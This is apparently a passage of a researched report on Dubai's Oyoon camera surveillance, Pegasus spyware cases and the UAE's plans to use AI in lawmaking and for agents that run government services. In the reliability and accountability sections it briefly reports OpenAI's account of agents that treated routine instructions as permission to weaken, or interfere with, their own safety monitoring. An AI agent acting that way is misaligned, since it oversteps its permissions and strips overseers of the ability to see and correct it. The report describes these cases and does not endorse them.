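The police have confirmed much of the claim about identification. Alrazooqi said that Oyoon monitors "the whole city from once you enter at the airport to when you leave". The claim that it can identify anyone is an inference, because the police have not published a map of the cameras or any test of their accuracy. If the cameras were inaccurate, people would still feel watched, and the police would stop more of the wrong people.

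The evidence is strongest for the claim that the state punishes peaceful criticism. Human Rights Watch cites Tayseer al-Najjar, a Jordanian journalist sentenced to three years in prison over Facebook posts from before he moved to the UAE. The judgment also cited remarks he allegedly made to his wife by phone, without explaining how the authorities got them. More recently, Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) reported in September that a South Sudanese commentator was still in prison without charge a year after his arrest. In November, Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) said the authorities had arbitrarily detained at least five Shia foreign residents since the war began.

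The clearest evidence that Dubai's police cameras lack independent limits is the federal data-protection law of 2021. As passed, it does not apply to government data, to government authorities that handle personal data, or to personal data held by security and judicial authorities. The UAE Data Office therefore could not have used the law against Dubai Police even if it had worked properly, and the new AI and Data Authority will be equally unable to unless the law changes. The Oyoon committee sets the standards for all CCTV in Dubai, according to OpenGov Asia, but it is not an independent check because it includes the State Security Agency. It is harder to prove that no court would intervene, though no ruling against Oyoon seems to have been published and the ruler appoints Dubai's judges.

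The conclusion about deterrence is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Human Rights Watch says that surveillance has caused extensive self-censorship. Daragh Murray, a law lecturer at Queen Mary University of London, told The New York Times, in the report that the Deccan Herald reprinted, that even benign surveillance can have an "unintended chilling effect". But the effect of the cameras is hard to isolate, because people who can go to prison for a Facebook post already have a good reason to keep quiet. Cameras probably add most to the risk of things people do face to face, such as meeting a journalist or joining a small protest. The rights groups' reports contain no case in which the police used Oyoon against a critic. Outsiders can't tell whether that is because the police don't use it that way or because the secrecy of political trials hides it.

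### Spyware is a separate matter

Critics often discuss Oyoon alongside Pegasus, a program made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Unlike street cameras, which record everyone who passes, Pegasus breaks into one chosen person's phone and copies what is on it. It needs neither cameras nor facial recognition.

The usual example is Ahmed Mansoor, the campaigner sentenced to ten years in 2018. Human Rights Watch wrote that the court convicted him on material taken from his phone after a Pegasus infection, and ADHRB repeated this. Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto group that investigated the attack, reported in 2016 only that someone had texted Mansoor links that would have installed Pegasus, and that he passed them to the researchers instead of opening them. His phone may have been infected later, but Citizen Lab's report does not show this. The Arab Center says that the evidence against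 him came from emails and WhatsApp messages with human-rights groups, which officers could have found on the devices they seized when they arrested him. A second trial gave him 15 years, and an appeal court upheld that sentence in March 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026). Both were federal cases in Abu Dhabi, and Dubai Police brought neither.

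In a judgment published in October 2021, the English High Court found it more likely than not that agents of Sheikh Mohammed, Dubai or the UAE had used Pegasus to hack or try to hack six people's phones, with his express or implied authority. He denied the allegations and said the findings were based on an incomplete picture, because neither Dubai nor the UAE had taken part in the case.

### Facial recognition in democracies

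Dubai's officials say Oyoon protects people without intruding on them. "We don't break the privacy of the people," the police chief, Lieutenant General Abdullah Khalifa Al Marri, said in 2023. "We are just monitoring." Alrazooqi said people were happy about it. Many residents may well be, since safety is one reason foreigners move to Dubai, but unhappy residents take a risk by saying so.

A better defence is that democracies do this too. In October 2026 the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported, in *تسوقك تحت المراقبة في أكسفورد .. مئات الكاميرات تمسح الوجوه في لندن*, that British police planned to run hundreds of fixed facial-recognition cameras on Oxford Street in London. Rights groups there also object, partly because they think oversight is too weak.

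Critics answer that people in those countries can challenge the police. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, won a ruling from the English Court of Appeal that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a short list of serious purposes, and normally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use in advance. These checks have not stopped the technology from spreading, as Oxford Street shows. But Bridges could sue the police and criticise them publicly without risking prison. A Dubai resident who tried the same would be challenging a force exempt from the data-protection law, in a country where harming the state's reputation online is a crime.

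## AI in lawmaking and government decisions: who is accountable

Since April 2025, Sheikh Mohammed has announced plans to use AI to help write the UAE's federal laws, advise the ministers who approve them and do much of the government's daily work. All three plans belong to the federal cabinet, which he chairs. They are separate from Abu Dhabi's plan for its own departments, although Sheikh Mansour, the president's brother, oversees the largest of the three.

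### How a federal law is made

A ministry that wants a new law must first get the cabinet's formal approval to prepare one. A committee of experts then sets out the problem with any emirate governments the subject concerns. A technical committee drafts the text and identifies whom it would affect. The cabinet approves the draft and sends it to the Federal National Council, as a legislation expert explained at a public session described in MFNCA's *Ministry of State for FNC Affairs Hosts Interactive Meeting on Federal Legislations* (2020).

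The Federal National Council can pass, amend or reject the bill, but the president and the Supreme Council, which consists of the seven rulers, make the final decision. If they object to an amendment, or if the Federal National Council rejects the whole bill, the president can still issue the law once the rulers have ratified it, according to the UAE Government's *Issuing federal laws and decrees*. Sheikh Mohammed chairs the cabinet that submits the bill and, as ruler of Dubai, also sits on the Supreme Council, where important decisions need the votes of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai.

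The president and the cabinet can also legislate faster by issuing a decree-law when a matter is urgent and the Supreme Council is not in session. A decree-law has the force of law without going through the Federal National Council first. According to the government's website, it must go to the rulers within a week, but the expert at the ministry's session said within a week of their next meeting, which could be much later. The 2021 laws on cybercrime and data protection were both decree-laws.

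Cabinet regulations and the decisions of individual ministers rank below these. They fill in the details of a law and don't need the council's opinion.

### The Regulatory Intelligence Office

The cabinet approved the Regulatory Intelligence Office on 14 April 2025. According to Al Amir, in *UAE to integrate AI into its legal system*, the office's first job is to build a "legislative map", a database linking federal and local laws to court rulings, official procedures and public services. AI is then supposed to track how each law affects the economy and society, compare it with laws abroad and keep proposing amendments. As a hypothetical example, if courts kept reaching opposite rulings on one clause of the labour law, the system should detect the pattern and suggest clearer wording.

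The cabinet's secretariat gave more details to 120 officials that May, in a session described in UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The AI would help at every stage, from the idea for a law through drafting to measuring its effects, and would simulate those effects before the law came into force. The secretariat wanted this because the number of regulations had grown a lot, some overlapped, and officials struggled to keep them up to date. Human legislators would still approve and issue everything.

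So far the office's main public result seems to be a white paper that the government launched at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. It proposes a "digital twin", a live electronic copy of all the country's rules that finds gaps and conflicts between laws and suggests changes. The cabinet's secretariat wrote the paper with the accounting firm PwC and with Presight, a G42 company, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Presight, which is based in Abu Dhabi, has therefore helped design a system for Sheikh Mohammed's cabinet. The government does not seem to have named any law or amendment that the AI proposed or drafted, so outsiders cannot yet compare its work with that of human drafters.

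### Would lawmaking be 70% faster?

The cabinet expected AI to speed up the issuing of laws by up to 70%. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders dispute the value of this in their May 2025 essay *AI-Generated Law*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that drafting rarely holds up a law, and that most of the time is spent bargaining over its contents, even among a small group of monarchs.

If a hypothetical law takes 12 months from idea to publication, including 2 months of drafting, cutting the drafting time by 70% saves 1.4 months, or about 12% of the total. Even if AI wrote the draft instantly, the saving would be 2 months, or about 17%. To make the whole process 70% shorter, the government would have to finish in 3.6 months, which would also leave less time for consultation and for the cabinet, the Federal National Council and the rulers to consider the law.

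The government could reply that its AI does more than draft laws. If research and impact studies took another 4 months in the same example, and AI cut those by 70% too, the total saving would be 4.2 months, or 35%, which is a real gain but half of what the cabinet promised. The government does not seem to have published how long its laws take now or which stages the 70% covers, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The rulers can also already issue a decree-law when they are in a hurry.

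By January 2026 the official emphasis had changed. One of the white paper's principles puts coherent and clear legislation ahead of "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. Coherence and clarity are a better aim than speed, and they suit the problem of overlapping rules that the secretariat described.

### Half the government on AI agents

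The much larger April 2026 target is to move half of the federal government to agentic AI within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mohammed said the agents are meant "for autonomous execution and decision-making". He added that the government would assess ministers, directors general and their organisations partly on how fast they adopted the new standards and how well they mastered AI tools. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that runs the project under Sheikh Mansour.

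In May the cabinet told each federal body to form a team headed by its minister or chief. It also approved a first list of services to convert, including services for foreign residents, and a plan to train 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The government launched its first four AI agents the same month, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* reported that in June the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days each to produce an agentic service.

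In August officials extended the project to policymaking by opening a "strategic track" that covers policies, forecasting and the assessment of government performance. In September the cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Adviser, whose assistants estimate the impact of proposed policies and laws, look up what other countries do and make recommendations to ministers. They also check whether departments carry out the cabinet's decisions, Al Amir reported. So AI can now analyse a bill for the ministers who vote on it, and the government plans to use agents to apply the resulting rules.

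Sheikh Mohammed presented FedAI, the shared technical platform, at a cabinet meeting on 25 November (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). Ministries can use it to choose approved models and suppliers, build agents and share the ones that work. The government can host open models on its own systems, which should protect data better than letting each department use whatever tools it finds online. Two days later, Al Bayan listed the first 17 partners, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, G42, Presight and Core42.

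Under the strategy approved that month, the government wants to cut the time its operations take by at least half and improve the "quality and accuracy" of its output by 90%, according to Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*. It also plans to let people request services in ordinary language through an assistant called Mira from March 2027. The accuracy target means little without a published starting point, since a 90% improvement on an unknown error rate could be large or small.

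Like Dubai's blockchain promise, the main target is also easy to meet if it is interpreted loosely. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of an Emirati finance company, said the country could reach 50% if that meant services in which AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He thought fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were much further off. Each ministry's team sets its own targets and indicators, and its minister has a personal interest in a high score.

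### Can officials rely on the AI?

The best-known warnings about reliability come from the Financial Times article *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, said that AI models still make things up and are not robust, so "we can't trust them." Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath, worried that a system might propose something that makes sense to a machine but no sense in a human society.

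Straub was talking about the models of April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 did 41% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, whereas the best agent of October 2025 had managed 2.5%. But in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

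De Vos's worry has held up better than Straub's because it is about judgement more than factual mistakes. A highly capable system could still recommend a tidy rule that nobody wants to live under. But several groups of people have to read a draft before it becomes law, and they have time to reject a strange proposal.

Agents that handle individual cases get much less attention. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that bias is a particular concern in a country with so many languages and cultures, and that governments must keep auditing their systems after launch. He also wanted them to settle in advance which decisions AI may make alone, which need human review and which people must make. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* said that a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom has few ways to expose errors.

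OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, classes the April plan as a "hazard". This verdict sounds harsher than others but deserves less weight, because software generates these labels from news stories and they are not the OECD's opinion. The label also means only that harm is plausible, and the entry records no actual harm.

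### New tools for hereditary rulers

Schneier and Sanders think made-up facts are a legitimate but secondary worry, since human drafters also make mistakes. Their main objection is that AI would give the UAE's hereditary rulers new tools to "express, enact, and enforce" what they want, while making the rulers' choices look objective.

Their argument depends on AI making complicated law easier to write. A human drafter can write only so many exceptions, but AI could write separate provisions for thousands of special cases. Whoever directs the AI can then decide each case in detail, and can hide a favour to a company or a friend among the rest. Readers may not notice such loopholes, which the political scientist Amy McKay calls "microlegislation", until somebody benefits.

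The danger of hidden loopholes is real, but it comes less from the rulers than from the people around them. Sheikh Mohammed and the other rulers have little need to hide a favour deep in a long law, because no elected official can block a decree-law. A ministry, a lobbyist or a contractor might hide one, because they have to get their wording past the cabinet. The companies that help design the system therefore need scrutiny. PwC, for instance, also advises businesses that have to obey the laws. There is no evidence that PwC or Presight has misused its position.

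The plan for automated enforcement is a stronger reason to worry about the rulers themselves. The cabinet's secretariat wants to connect laws directly to government databases so that the system can monitor compliance and enforce the rules immediately. This would be convenient for late licence fees but alarming for a law against damaging the state's reputation, because a harsh law does less harm when officials lack the time to enforce it against everyone or choose not to. The secretariat did not say which laws it had in mind.

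Schneier and Sanders call the idea "not necessarily terrible" and not really new, since Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a local law written by ChatGPT in 2023 and Ohio has used AI since 2020 to prune its administrative rules. They were most interested in a promise of interactive platforms where the public could comment on legislation, which might spread power instead of concentrating it. The digital twin could also help if anyone could query it, because journalists and small businesses could use it to look for the loopholes that AI had made easier to write.

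A platform for public feedback on laws is a good idea, but it would be hard to make work in the UAE, and the government does not seem to have opened one yet. Schneier and Sanders want residents to hold the government to its promise, but residents who criticise a law too sharply online can go to prison. A platform could still collect useful complaints about parking rules or company licences, where speaking frankly carries little risk.

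Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute partly defended the UAE's system in the Financial Times. He said autocratic government has made it easier for the country to digitalise because officials can move fast and experiment. The record of online services supports him. But the UAE moves fast partly because nobody outside the government can hold up a project, which also makes it harder to stop one that is going wrong.

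### Who answers when an agent decides?

Aben Pagar, a risk consultant at Konexo, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* that every AI system should have a named owner, and that people should be able to get an explanation of its decisions and, where necessary, challenge them. He praised the ambition of Gulf governments but said their AI rules were often stronger on paper than in daily practice.

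The UAE has partly met the first requirement. A minister or chief heads the AI team in each federal body and answers to the cabinet. An article in The Week, an Indian news magazine, supports this division of labour, in which agents carry out tasks and officials keep the consequential judgements. It also notes that when one agent acts across several departments' systems, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

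Challenging a decision is harder. Suppose an engineer in Sharjah applies to renew her residence permit, and an AI agent refuses because it has confused her with someone of the same name who owes a large fine. It isn't clear that agents will be allowed to refuse permits, but the government's public introduction to the project, UAE Government (2026), says they may "make decisions".

She would probably start by asking to speak to a person. The government promises human support when needed in its guide for designing these services, but the guide's public introduction does not mention appeals or whether that person could overrule the agent. She could also complain to the authority that issues permits, or apply again, but either way the authority would be reviewing its own decision.

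She could then go to court, since UAE courts can generally annul unlawful administrative decisions. But a lawsuit is slow and expensive for someone whose right to stay is running out, and a judge may be reluctant to interfere because officials have wide discretion over who may live in the country. She would also have to show what went wrong, and the government does not seem to have published any rule that entitles her to see the agent's records.

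Other protections would not help her much. The 2021 data-protection law lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but as passed it does not cover government bodies. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that the Federal National Council can question ministers about their performance. But the council cannot overturn a refusal, and as a foreigner she cannot vote for its members.

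A tired clerk could make the same mistake, and the person refused would have the same few options. AI did not create this weakness, but it could make the consequences much larger, because one badly designed agent can refuse thousands of people before anyone notices the pattern.

The government's two main answers both keep a person in charge. In August 2026 it adopted the rule "human leads, AI enables" for the strategic track, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. The white paper on lawmaking has a similar principle, that an authorised person stays in command at every critical point. Both are hard to reconcile with Sheikh Mohammed's own description of AI that runs a series of actions "without human intervention". The white paper's principle also depends largely on which points count as critical, and an official who is assessed on speed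 has a reason to count few.

The second answer is a monitoring system. Al Olama, the AI minister, told a panel in Dubai in October 2026 that the federal government has a "control tower" that records what its agents do and how they reach decisions. Both AI systems and employees can audit those records continuously, Emarat Al Youm reported. Good records would help an official discover that an agent had been confusing people with the same name, and they would make the engineer's case far stronger if a court could order the government to produce them. But agents sometimes interfere with the systems that monitor them, as OpenAI found, so the government needs auditors willing to report bad news.

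Those auditors all work for the executive, as does the AI and Data Authority, which Al Olama chairs. Only the Federal National Council and the courts are formally outside it, and of the two, only the courts can overturn a decision.

Al Olama has asked for more than this from private companies. In an October interview with CNBC, reported by Al Bayan, he said the UAE would not slow AI down and that the real debate should be about holding AI companies accountable for what they do. His government could apply the same principle to itself by publishing the control tower's error rates and giving people a right to see the record of any decision against them.
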